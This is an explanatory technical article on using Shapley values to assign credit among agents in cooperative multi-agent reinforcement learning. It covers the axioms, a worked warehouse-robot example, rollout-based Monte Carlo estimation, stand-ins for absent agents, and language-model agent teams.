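# Shapley values for explaining multi-agent reinforcement learning

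## Teams with a shared reward, Shapley values and SHAP

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. In many applications the agents form a team and receive one shared reward, such as the number of parcels that a group of warehouse robots delivers in an hour. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing such a joint result among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, the study of what groups of players can achieve together. Machine learning researchers have since used it to train teams of agents and to explain what each member of a trained team contributes. SHAP, a related family of methods, applies the same rule to the input features of a single model.

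### States, actions, policies and returns

In single-agent reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, a description of the current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness, and the agent receives a number called the reward. For a delivery robot, the state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the location of the nearest parcel. The actions might be moving in one of four directions, picking up a parcel and putting it down, and the reward might be 1 for each delivery and 0 otherwise.

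An agent that looked only at the next reward would never walk across the warehouse to fetch anything, so the quantity that matters is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives after two empty steps adds $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$ to the return. With $\gamma = 1$ the return is the plain sum, which suits tasks that end after a fixed time.

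The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. It usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. Both the policy and the environment can involve chance, so the same starting state can lead to different returns, and researchers work with averages. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Many learning methods alternate between estimating these quantities and shifting the policy towards actions with higher estimates. In large problems a neural network represents the policy, and a developer can learn very little from its parameters about why the agent acts as it does.

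### Why a team's reward hides who earned it

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual model of a fully cooperative task. At every step, all $n$ agents choose their actions at the same time. Together, these actions form the joint action, which determines how the environment changes and what reward the agents all share. Each agent typically sees only part of the state and chooses actions based on its own history of observations and actions. One could treat the team as a single large agent, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint actions. Giving each agent a separate policy avoids this problem but creates a new one.

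Suppose three robots deliver six parcels in an hour, earning a team reward of 6. The reward is the same whether each robot carried two parcels or one carried all six while another stood idle and the third blocked an aisle. Working out how much each agent or action contributed to a reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it matters both during and after training. Agents explore while they learn, trying actions whose effects they do not yet know. If one robot makes an excellent move just as two others blunder, the low team reward counts against that move. Foerster and colleagues point out that this makes each agent's learning signal very noisy, particularly in large teams.

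Designers can sometimes give each agent its own reward, but Foerster and colleagues say that such rewards are often unavailable in cooperative tasks and often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice for the common good. For example, a robot rewarded only for its own deliveries has no reason to hold a door open for another robot.

*Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that giving every agent the team's total reward is equivalent to dividing the credit equally. Dividing the total by the number of agents, $n$, doesn't change which policy maximises it, so the shared reward is equivalent to giving each agent $1/n$ of the total, whatever it did.

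The same problem now arises in teams of language models. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI in which one model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into parts and hands them to subagents that work in parallel. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed, for two stated reasons, "credit assignment ambiguity" and unstable training. Whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did their parts well. Freezing the subagents avoids the problem because they then learn nothing from the outcome. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) instead presents a method that trains both a planner and its workers, all of them roles played by one language model. Besides the shared reward, each worker gets its own credit, which is the score of the finished run minus the score of the same run with that worker's part masked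 out. The paper describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value. Its accuracy depends on how far the workers can substitute for one another, as a small example below shows.

### The Shapley value in two forms

A coalitional game consists of a set of players $N$ and a payoff function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every coalition $S$. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full team. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines $v(S)$ as the amount that the members of $S$ can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. For a cooperative team of agents, $v(S)$ is more often the expected team reward when only the agents in $S$ act. The absent agents' actions then have to be replaced, for instance with a no-op, an action that does nothing.

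When player $i$ joins coalition $S$, the payoff changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, which is the player's marginal contribution to $S$. This number depends on who is there already. A second driver adds little to a car that has one, and a great deal to a car that has none. Shapley's solution is to let the players arrive one by one in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and to take the average:

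$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{O} \Big[ v\big(P_i(O) \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(O)\big) \Big].$$

Here $O$ runs over the $n!$ possible orders and $P_i(O)$ is the set of players who arrive before $i$ in order $O$. In Shapley's words, the result measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders put the same players in front of $i$, so one can group them and sum over coalitions instead. If $S$ has $s$ members, they can arrive in $s!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining players can arrive in $(n-s-1)!$ ways after. Dividing the product by the $n!$ possible orders gives the weight $w(s)$ of each coalition of that size. The subset form is then a sum over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$:

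$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(s)\, \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big], \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

The weights give every coalition size equal influence, however many coalitions of that size exist. The Shapley value of $i$ is therefore the average of $n$ numbers: its average marginal contribution to coalitions of size 0, to coalitions of size 1, and so on up to $n-1$. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of players because there are $2^n$ coalitions: 8 for three players, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

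Beechey and colleagues illustrate the rule with a parliament of 100 seats in which parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2. A bill needs a majority, so any two parties can pass it but no party can pass it alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party joins second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C holds only two seats.

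### Three robots

Let robots A, B and C work in a small warehouse with ten parcels to deliver. A can do the whole job alone, and so can B. Together they still deliver ten, because there are no more parcels. C cannot lift a parcel, and it gets in the way of the others, who manage only six whenever it is present. Writing AB for the coalition of A and B, the payoffs are

$$v(A)=v(B)=v(AB)=10,\quad v(C)=0,\quad v(AC)=v(BC)=v(ABC)=6,$$

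and an empty warehouse delivers nothing. Three players can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 10 | −4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 10 | −4 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.33 | −2.67 |

If A comes first, it raises the payoff from 0 to 10. B then adds nothing, whether it arrives before or after C, and C lowers the payoff from 10 to 6. The two orders that begin with B give the same results with A and B swapped. If C comes first, it doesn't change the payoff, because there is nobody to obstruct. The next robot, A or B, then adds 6, and the last one adds nothing. Column A sums to 26, and dividing by the six orders gives 4.33. Column B is the same. Column C sums to −16, which gives −2.67. The three values add up to 6, the payoff of the full team.

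The subset form gives the same value. A adds 10 to the empty coalition, an average of 3 to the coalitions of one (0 to B and 6 to C), and 0 to the coalition of B and C. The mean of 10, 3 and 0 is 4.33.

A simpler method than the Shapley value is to remove one robot from the full team and credit it with the difference in deliveries. Without A the team still delivers six parcels, so A's credit is 0, and so is B's. Without C the team delivers ten, so C's credit is −4. The credits add up to −4 even though the team delivered six parcels, and A and B, the two robots that can do the work, get nothing. The masking credit in *Who Deserves the Reward?* has this form. The older difference reward, which is the team's reward minus the reward it would have had without one agent's action, has the same weakness, because when two agents can replace each other, removing either one doesn't change the reward.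 The Shapley value avoids this problem because it also counts the coalitions in which the substitute is missing.

Removing a player from the full team is still the right calculation for some decisions, because a Shapley value is a share of a joint result and does not predict what happens when a player leaves. A warehouse manager who switches C off gains four parcels, not the 2.67 that C's Shapley value suggests. With C gone, A and B divide ten parcels and have a value of 5 each, so their lower scores of 4.33 included part of the damage C did. Switching off A would lose no parcels as long as B keeps running, even though A's score is 4.33.

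### What singles the rule out

Any number of rules could divide six parcels among three robots. The case for Shapley's rests on four conditions, or axioms, which together leave no other choice:

- Efficiency. The shares add up to what the full team achieves beyond the empty coalition: $\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry. Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. Robots A and B are such a pair.
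- Linearity. If the payoff is a weighted sum of two payoffs, the shares are the same weighted sum: $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta w) = \alpha\phi_i(u) + \beta\phi_i(w)$. When a team's reward is parcels delivered minus half the electricity used, one can work out each robot's share of the deliveries and of the electricity separately and then combine them.
- Nullity. A player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. A fourth robot, switched off in a corner where nobody needs to pass, would be a case.

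Some texts list three axioms instead of four because Shapley's original efficiency axiom implies nullity. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, that axiom covered any coalition $T$ that carries the game, meaning that players outside $T$ never affect a payoff. The shares within $T$ must add up to $v(T)$. Adding an idle player to $T$ doesn't change this total, so the idle player's share must be zero.

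With efficiency in the weaker form given above, nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, though Beechey and colleagues mistakenly say it does. The equal split, $v(N)/n$ for everyone when the empty coalition earns nothing, satisfies efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but it gives the robot in the corner as much as the rest. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* make the general point that dropping any one of the nullity, symmetry or additivity axioms lets in other rules. The mistake matters here because Wang and colleagues found that the ordinary shared reward is divided equally. Of the four axioms, a shared reward therefore breaks only nullity, as when it credits C with two parcels in the warehouse.

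### SHAP

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, applies the same formula to a game in which the players are a model's input features and the payoff is its output for one particular input. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* for models that turn an input into a prediction. The calculation starts from the average prediction, which is the best guess when nothing is known about the input, and reveals the features one at a time. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known, averaged over all orders of revealing the features. For example, a model might predict a delivery time in minutes as three times the distance plus twice the number of parcels, where both features average 2 and vary independently. The average prediction is then 10. For a trip with distance 4 and one parcel, the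 model predicts 14, which is 4 above the average. The SHAP values that add up to this difference are +6 for the distance and −2 for the number of parcels.

Most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing, so the payoff of a partial set of features $S$ needs a definition. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values that the hidden features might take, given the known features. This gives $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $f$ is the model, $X$ a random input and $x_S$ the known values. A common shortcut is to treat the hidden features as independent of the known ones and fill them in with values from the whole dataset. This is easier to compute, but it can feed the model combinations that never occur, such as a robot whose coordinates lie inside a wall. In either version, the SHAP values describe how the model uses its inputs, so if the model has learned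 a false rule about deliveries, they will reflect that rule.

### Agents as players, features as players

These two games explain different things about a team of agents. If the agents are the players and the team's reward is the payoff, Shapley values indicate how much each agent contributed to that reward. They can also indicate which observed features influenced something about a single agent, with those features as the players and the thing to be explained as the payoff. A developer may well need both. The robot example identifies C as the source of the trouble but does not explain why C keeps driving into the aisle. To explain that, the payoff could be the probability that C's policy assigns to turning left at a given moment, with C's position, battery reading and distance from the nearest robot as the players. Beechey and colleagues study how features influence an agent. Their definitions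 have to go beyond ordinary SHAP because an agent that acts without some piece of information also ends up in different states later.

Shapley-based explanations mostly treated features as the players until Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, treated agents as the players to explain a trained team. They estimate each agent's value from simulated games with and without it. Wang and colleagues had already used Shapley values to train teams, with each agent learning from an estimate of its own share instead of the common reward. Heuillet and colleagues note that this earlier work was concerned with performance rather than explanation. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also used Shapley values for training but estimated the shares differently.

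How accurate the credits need to be depends on their purpose. During training, the credits alter the policies, so the team changes as it is being measured, and a crude estimate is good enough if the agents end up playing well. In an explanation, the policies stay fixed and the developer relies on the credits to understand the team, so an error in them misleads the developer. The values of Heuillet and colleagues are also averages over many episodes. A developer can use them to show that a robot lowers the team's deliveries in general, but not to explain a single bad hour or one wrong turn.

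## Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it from the team

The Shapley formula requires the payoff of every partial team, but a trained team normally acts as a whole. A developer can find the missing payoffs by running the environment with some agents switched off and recording the reward. These simulated runs, in which the agents' policies stay fixed, are called rollouts. Heuillet and colleagues' method relies on rollouts and works with any learning algorithm, because it uses only the agents' actions and the shared reward.

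### The Monte Carlo algorithm

The algorithm handles one agent at a time. For agent $i$ it takes these steps:

1. Draw a random coalition that contains $i$.
2. Run an episode in which the members of the coalition follow their trained policies, and record the team's reward, $r_{+i}$. Every agent outside the coalition gets a stand-in behaviour, such as standing still.
3. Take $i$ out of the coalition, run another episode and record the reward, $r_{-i}$.
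4. Repeat these steps $M$ times and average the differences:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(r_{+i}^{m} - r_{-i}^{m}\big).$$

If three draws for robot A in the warehouse example produce A alone, then A with C, then all three robots, the differences are 10, 6 and 0. The estimate is their average, 5.33, against a true value of 4.33. More draws tend to bring the estimate closer to the true value.

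Heuillet and colleagues adapted this procedure from a method for explaining predictions. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* illustrates the original method with a model that predicts apartment prices. In one draw, the model predicts €320,000 for a 50-square-metre apartment near a park and €310,000 when a cat ban is added, so the ban's contribution in that draw is −€10,000. Features not yet specified take their values from a randomly chosen apartment, so another draw may give a different contribution. In a team of agents, an episode replaces the prediction, and the stand-in behaviour replaces the randomly drawn feature values.

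Heuillet and colleagues' pseudocode runs the coalition with agent $i$ both times, so taken literally it would give every agent an expected value of zero. This is apparently a misprint, since their formula subtracts the reward without the agent. In *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024) print a version that runs the coalition once with the agent and once without it.

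### Cost and accuracy

Each difference takes two rollouts, so computing $M$ differences for each of $n$ agents takes $2Mn$ rollouts. This total grows in proportion to the size of the team, much more slowly than the $2^n$ coalitions in the exact calculation. Heuillet and colleagues describe the amount of computation as independent of the number of agents, but this is true only of each agent's own estimate.

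They report computation times for Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples that grow back unless the agents strip a tree bare. With five agents and a six-core desktop processor, the calculation took about one hour for $M = 100$, five hours for $M = 500$ and ten hours for $M = 1{,}000$. The longest run used 10,000 rollouts, or about one every 3.6 seconds.

Chance affects the exact calculation too. When rewards vary from episode to episode, a single episode does not give a coalition's expected reward, so Heuillet and colleagues averaged 1,000 episodes per coalition to get what they call exact values. For three agents this takes 8,000 rollouts, a third more than the 6,000 that the sampling method needs with $M = 1{,}000$. If rewards vary equally in all coalitions, spreading those 6,000 rollouts evenly over the eight coalitions would give a standard error about 40% smaller than sampling does,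 because each rollout contributes to all three agents' estimates. For twenty agents, however, the exact calculation would take about a billion rollouts, while sampling would take 40,000.

The sampling method can use a single episode per coalition because it doesn't need an accurate estimate for any one coalition. Each difference is correct on average, and the errors tend to cancel over many draws. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for feature explanations, drawing coalitions and feature values together.

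How quickly the errors cancel depends on the spread of the differences. If a single difference has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

For robot A, the standard deviation is 4.53, so the standard error is 0.45 after 100 draws, 0.14 after 1,000 and 0.045 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. In Harvest, increasing computation from one hour to ten makes the estimates about three times as precise.

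Ruggeri and colleagues reduce the spread itself by starting both rollouts of a pair with the same random seed. The same random events then occur in both, at least until the agent's presence changes what happens. If parcels happen to arrive slowly in one simulated hour, they arrive slowly with and without the robot, so much of the effect of the slow arrivals cancels out in the difference.

The same rollouts can also be used to credit several agents. Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling*, part of an open-source library for explaining neural networks, draws a random order of the features and adds them one by one to a baseline input, crediting each feature with the change it makes. Applied to agents, one order requires $n+1$ rollouts, from the empty coalition to the full team, and gives a difference for every agent. A thousand orders of five agents would take 6,000 rollouts instead of 10,000. The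 credits from each order also add up exactly to the reward of the full team minus that of the empty coalition. Kolpaczki's thesis covers algorithms that approximate Shapley values with as few payoff evaluations as possible, which is especially useful here because each evaluation is a whole episode.

### Why coalition sizes need equal chances

A random coalition can mean several things. The obvious way to draw one is to toss a coin for each teammate, which makes all subsets equally likely. This gives the wrong answer. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so the algorithm must first draw the number of teammates, with equal chances for $0, 1, \dots, n-1$, and then choose that many at random. Each coalition then comes up with a probability equal to its weight $w(s)$ in the subset form, as Ruggeri and colleagues specify. Drawing a random order and taking everyone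 who arrives before $i$ has the same effect. For robot A, the two ways of drawing compare as follows:

| Robots already present | A adds | Probability with equal chances for each size | Probability with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| C | 6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Average contribution of A | | 4.33 | 4 |

With coin tosses, B's average is also 4, and C's is −3. These averages, called Banzhaf values, add up to 5, although the team delivers six parcels. Beechey and colleagues mention them as an alternative to Shapley values that does not follow from the same axioms. Here they violate the efficiency axiom, so they can be used to compare agents but do not divide up the team's reward.

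The difference is much larger in big teams, where coin tosses almost always produce coalitions of about half the team. In a team of 21 identical robots, any one of which can deliver all ten parcels alone, a robot adds something only when it joins the empty coalition. If every coalition size is equally likely, this happens in one draw out of 21, and every robot gets its fair share of 0.48 parcels. With coin tosses, it happens about once in a million draws. A run with $M = 1{,}000$ would almost certainly give all 21 robots a value of zero, and a developer might conclude that none of them does any work.

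Heuillet and colleagues write "a random subset of players", which could describe either way of drawing, and their pseudocode leaves the draw to a helper function. Anyone who reuses the method should check that function. Comparing its results with exact Shapley values in a small team is only a weak test, because the two ways of drawing give similar values there. In the warehouse example, the values differ by about 8% for A and B and by 12.5% for C.

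A biased coin connects the two values. Let each teammate join with probability $q$, and let $m_i(q)$ be agent $i$'s average contribution to the coalitions that result. At $q = 1/2$ this is the Banzhaf value. Averaged over all values of $q$ between 0 and 1, it is the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 m_i(q)\,dq.$$

For robot A, $m_A(q) = 10(1-q)^2 + 6q(1-q)$, and the integral is again 4.33. An algorithm could therefore draw a new $q$ for every coalition and then toss the biased coins. If it uses only a few fixed values of $q$, an error remains. The plain average over $q = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$ is 4.67, and drawing more coalitions at these three points would not correct it. *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values* (Pollmann and Staudacher, 2026) explains why Owen sampling, a 2021 method of this family, is biased and proposes unbiased replacements. Some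 use stratified sampling, which draws separately from different parts of the range, and others use importance sampling, which draws some cases more often and then corrects their weights.

### Predators of equal and unequal speed

Heuillet and colleagues tested their estimates in a predator-prey game, where three predators chase one prey around a two-dimensional world with obstacles. The predators earn a reward for catching the prey and lose points for hitting an obstacle or trying to leave the screen. Because the outcome of training depends on chance, they trained five models with the same settings. They computed the Shapley values with $M = 1{,}000$ and random actions for absent predators, then compared them with the number of times each predator caught the prey over 10,000 episodes.

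In the first experiment, all three predators had a speed of 1.0 and the prey a speed of 1.3. Although the predators were identical, their catches differed markedly, and their Shapley values followed the same order. They had evidently learned different roles. In the second experiment, the predators had speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The fastest had the highest Shapley value and the slowest the lowest, again in line with their catches. When the researchers varied the speed of a single predator, its Shapley value rose with its speed.

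Catches are easy to count but measure only part of a predator's contribution. A predator that drives the prey towards a teammate helps the team without catching anything, and contributions like this are the reason a developer would want Shapley values. If the values always matched the catch counts, the developer could just count catches, which takes much less computation. The speed experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the speeds themselves and knew which predator had the advantage. A harder test would include a predator that helps without making catches, so that its Shapley value and catch count should differ.

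Heuillet and colleagues also compared the sampled values with the exact ones. When the predators had equal speeds, the average gap was 5%. When their speeds differed, it was 8% for the two faster predators but 53% for the slowest. The slowest predator's percentage was large because its values were close to zero: an error of 0.5 is 1% of a value of 50 but 50% of a value of 1. When values are this small, the error in reward units is more informative than the percentage, and developers should be careful about interpreting the value's sign. The sampled and exact values used the same stand-in for absent agents, so the comparison shows that the sampling works, but not whether the stand-in was sensible.

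### What an absent agent should do

In most environments, an agent can't be removed outright, because the simulator requires an action from it at every step and its teammates may have learned to observe its position. Heuillet and colleagues compared three ways to replace an absent agent's actions: a no-op that keeps it in place, random actions, or the actions of a randomly chosen agent in the coalition, ideally one with the same role. The last option is closest to how SHAP fills in hidden features.

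All three stand-ins (no-op, random actions and a teammate's actions) gave a plausible picture of how the agents compare, but the values were far apart. In Harvest, the average gap between no-op and what the paper calls "random player action", apparently the teammate's actions, was 73.1 reward units. Random actions and the teammate's actions differed by only 20.5. The team earned about 450 units, or 90 for each of the five agents if shared equally, so the choice of stand-in can change an agent's value by most of its size. Random and copied actions may have given similar results because a copied action makes little sense in another place. If a teammate turns left towards an apple, the same move may take the absent agent into a wall.

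Heuillet and colleagues favour no-op as the most neutral stand-in for a removed agent. They argue that agents moving at random disturb the game, by hitting the edges of the map or stripping trees bare, and that the resulting losses lower the Shapley values. The efficiency axiom casts doubt on this explanation, because it requires the values to sum to the full team's reward minus the empty coalition's. The full team has no stand-ins, so the choice of stand-in can change the total only through the empty coalition, where every agent is replaced. If random movers did damage there, they would lower that coalition's reward and so raise the total.

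The reported gaps imply that random actions and no-op differed by at least 52.6 units per agent. If the values of five agents all fell by that much, five random movers would have to earn at least 263 units more than five motionless agents, over half of what the trained team earns. This is quite possible, since agents moving at random will pick some apples, but it would be a different reason for the fall than the one Heuillet and colleagues give. Alternatively, their algorithm may not have drawn coalitions with the Shapley weights, in which case the total fall in the values would not have to match the difference in earnings.

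An agent that stands still can also affect the team, because it still takes up space. The warehouse payoffs assumed that an absent C is off the floor altogether. If the no-op instead leaves C parked in the aisle, where it obstructs the others just as much, then A, B and the pair AB each deliver only six parcels without C, and adding C changes nothing. A and B now get Shapley values of 3 each, and C's rises from −2.67 to 0, which hides the fault the developer was looking for.

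A motionless agent can also help its team. Ruggeri and colleagues, who also used no-op, observed that when the predators have closed in, the prey may bump into one that has stopped. The catch then counts towards a coalition that excludes that predator, which makes the predator's contribution look smaller.

Researchers must choose what counts as doing nothing. Predators in this game have momentum and would glide on if they merely stopped accelerating, so Ruggeri and colleagues defined the no-op as braking. They also studied a mobile-phone base station with three antennas, each controlled by an agent that adjusts its tilt to give more phones a good signal. For the no-op, they set an antenna's transmission power to zero, which no agent can do during normal operation, so that its phones had to use the other antennas. The resulting values measure each antenna's worth to the network. Keeping the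 current tilt, the obvious no-op, would leave the antenna serving its phones. The values would then measure the worth of the agent's adjustments, which is closer to judging its policy.

A developer can choose how to simulate an agent's removal based on what might happen to it in practice. No-op suits a robot that might break down on the spot. If the robot might be taken off the floor, the simulation should delete it. If a simpler controller might take over, that controller is the natural stand-in. MACIE, a method from Weinberg (2025), allows for this last case by replacing an agent's actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy. When none of these cases clearly applies, the developer can compute the values with two stand-ins to see which conclusions depend on the choice.

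Some systems need no stand-in for a removed agent. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which language models of different sizes compete for tasks and help score one another's proposals. The system can run with any subset of its models, so a coalition's payoff is the accuracy it achieves. In the version without memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value for every task type and difficulty level, even where the system chose other models more often to do the work. The paper attributes this to the largest model's part in the scoring, which a count of completed tasks would have missed.

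### How teammates react to the gap

Even with a well-chosen stand-in, the remaining agents may behave oddly, because they learned to act in a full team and a partial one puts them in situations they never met in training. A robot that always received parcels from A, for example, may wait at the handover point for ever. The coalition's low reward then reflects the robot's inexperience as well as the loss of A's work, and A's Shapley value includes both.

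*Stronger-MAS* (2025) illustrates how closely agents can adapt to one another. The paper describes training two language-model agents to plan paths together, one using tools and the other writing code. The trained pair solved 96.0% of the tasks, but success fell to 6.0% when the researchers swapped the two policies so that each agent did the other's job. In such a team, replacing an agent's policy with a teammate's is very disruptive, so a Shapley value computed this way would mostly measure how specialised the roles are.

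Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, analyse the problem for teams of language models that pass messages to one another. They prove that replacing an agent's message with an empty one changes what later agents read, and that the resulting error in the credit does not shrink as the number of rollouts grows. They treat this change as a bias because they want to measure the worth of a particular message. A Shapley value measures the worth of the agent's presence, so teammates' reactions to its absence are part of what it should capture. But the size of the error varies from one point in the conversation to another, so an agent can still outrank a better one merely because its teammates handle an empty message badly.

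Their own method, C3, keeps the agent in place. It returns to the moment before a message, draws several alternative messages from the same agent and lets the rest of the team finish the task after each one. Each message gets credit for how much better it did than the alternatives. Later agents always read a normal message, which largely avoids the problem of unfamiliar situations. In a team of two agents, with four completed runs per message, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen runs per message. The correlation between two such references was 0.73. The method requires a record of everything that affects what happens next, which text-based teams can often provide and robots usually can't.

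*MAGIC* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary multi-agent learning. During training, it replaces one agent's action with several valid alternatives and uses a learned model of the environment to predict how its teammates' future would change.

Both methods compare an agent with its own other options, so they cannot replace the Shapley value for judging whether the team needs the agent at all. C3 would give no credit to an agent that always does the same thing, whether excellent or useless, because all its alternatives are equally good.

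### Learning which agents can act at random

Another approach for larger teams avoids coalitions altogether. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents EMAI, which trains a second set of agents to choose, at every step, which members of the original team should act at random. These masking agents learn to keep the team's expected reward as close as possible to its normal level, estimated from 500 games, while earning a bonus for each agent they randomise. An agent they rarely randomise counts as important. In seven tasks, EMAI identified important agents more faithfully than three other methods, with relative improvements of 11% to 118%.

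EMAI takes account of combinations of agents and delayed effects without running every coalition, but its scores are probabilities and don't divide up the team's reward. The objective also ignores the direction of a change in reward, so an agent whose removal would improve the result can look as important as one that the team depends on. Interchangeable agents can also receive different scores. In the warehouse, the masking agents could randomise A or B, but not both, with little effect on the reward, provided that the random robot stays out of the way. They might learn to randomise A and spare B, which would make B appear important and A superfluous. The Shapley value gives the two robots the same score.

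### Deleting an agent or retraining without it

All the methods so far leave the remaining agents' policies unchanged. A developer can instead train a new team for every coalition, so that $v(S)$ is the reward the agents in $S$ achieve after learning to work without the others. Suppose one robot has learned to hold a door open while two others carry parcels through it. If a developer removes the door holder without retraining the carriers, they stand in front of a closed door, and the door holder gets credit for every parcel. After retraining, the carriers might use another entrance and deliver almost as much, so the door holder would get very little credit.

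The results in *Stronger-MAS* are enough to calculate such values for two agents. The tool-using agent solved 11.0% of the tasks when it trained and worked alone, and the coding agent 14.5%. After joint training, they solved the 96.0% mentioned above. If an empty team solves nothing, the tool user adds 11.0 points when it joins first and 81.5 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 46.25. The coding agent's value is 49.75. Most of each value comes from cooperation, since the two success rates for working alone add up to only 25.5%. Joint training was essential to this cooperation, as the two agents that had trained separately solved just 16.0% when combined.

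Values based on retraining help with decisions about a future team, such as how many robots to buy or which roles to fill. They explain the existing team poorly, because the policies in the smaller coalitions are not the ones that produced its behaviour. A robot with useful hardware could have a high value after retraining even if its current policy doesn't use that hardware.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Ten agents form 1,023 non-empty coalitions, and each would need several training runs because chance affects what a team learns. With five runs per coalition, as many as Heuillet and colleagues used for their predators, the calculation would take 5,115 runs. Removing one agent at a time and retraining the rest five times would take only 55 runs, including five for the full team. But this method has the same weakness as the difference reward when two robots can replace each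 other.

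## Contributions at each moment and the roles they reveal

A robot with a high average Shapley value over 1,000 episodes may have stood idle in the one episode that a developer wants to understand. Heuillet and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their averages and explain that episodes are hard to compare because chance events and the agents' own random choices differ from one to the next. A difference in reward between an episode with an agent and one without it may therefore not be due to that agent. One remedy is to start all the simulations from the same moment.

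### Local and global values

Ruggeri and colleagues do this by making the payoff depend on the state. For a state $s$ and a coalition $C$, they define

$$v(s, C) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R_{t+1} \,\Big|\, S_0 = s,\ \pi_C\Big],$$

where $\pi_C$ lets the members of $C$ follow their trained policies while all other agents take a no-op. This is the expected return from $s$ onward, without discounting. Putting it into the Shapley formula gives each agent's local Shapley value, its expected contribution from that moment to the end of the episode. The global Shapley value uses the expected return of a whole episode from a random starting state, which is what Heuillet and colleagues estimated.

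To compute a local value, the developer picks a state from a recorded episode and uses the same sampling method as before, but starts both rollouts of each pair from that state with the same random seed. Repeating this at every step of the episode gives a curve of local values for each agent.

The shared seed helps because of how the variance of a difference behaves:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_{+i} - R_{-i}) = \mathrm{Var}(R_{+i}) + \mathrm{Var}(R_{-i}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R_{+i}, R_{-i}).$$

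The covariance between the returns with and without the agent is zero when the two runs use separate seeds and usually positive when they share one. If, for a given coalition, each return has a standard deviation of 3 and their correlation is 0.8, sharing a seed reduces the variance of their difference from 18 to 3.6, so a fifth of the rollouts gives the same precision. Sharing a seed does not reduce the variation between coalitions. It also helps less if the agent's presence changes how many random numbers the simulator draws, because the two runs then use the same numbers for different events.

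The method needs a simulator that can return to any moment in an episode, including details that no agent observes, such as which parcels are about to arrive. Game engines can often do this, but a real warehouse can't be reset this way. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment when no simulator exists, but the model's errors then carry over into the values.

Averaging the local values over the possible starting states gives exactly the global value, by linearity. Ruggeri and colleagues leave that average to future work and instead average over every step of several episodes. A reward earned at step 10 then counts in the local values of eleven steps (0 to 10), while one earned at step 0 counts in only one. This gives later contributions more weight, so an agent that contributes early looks less important than it would in an average over starting states.

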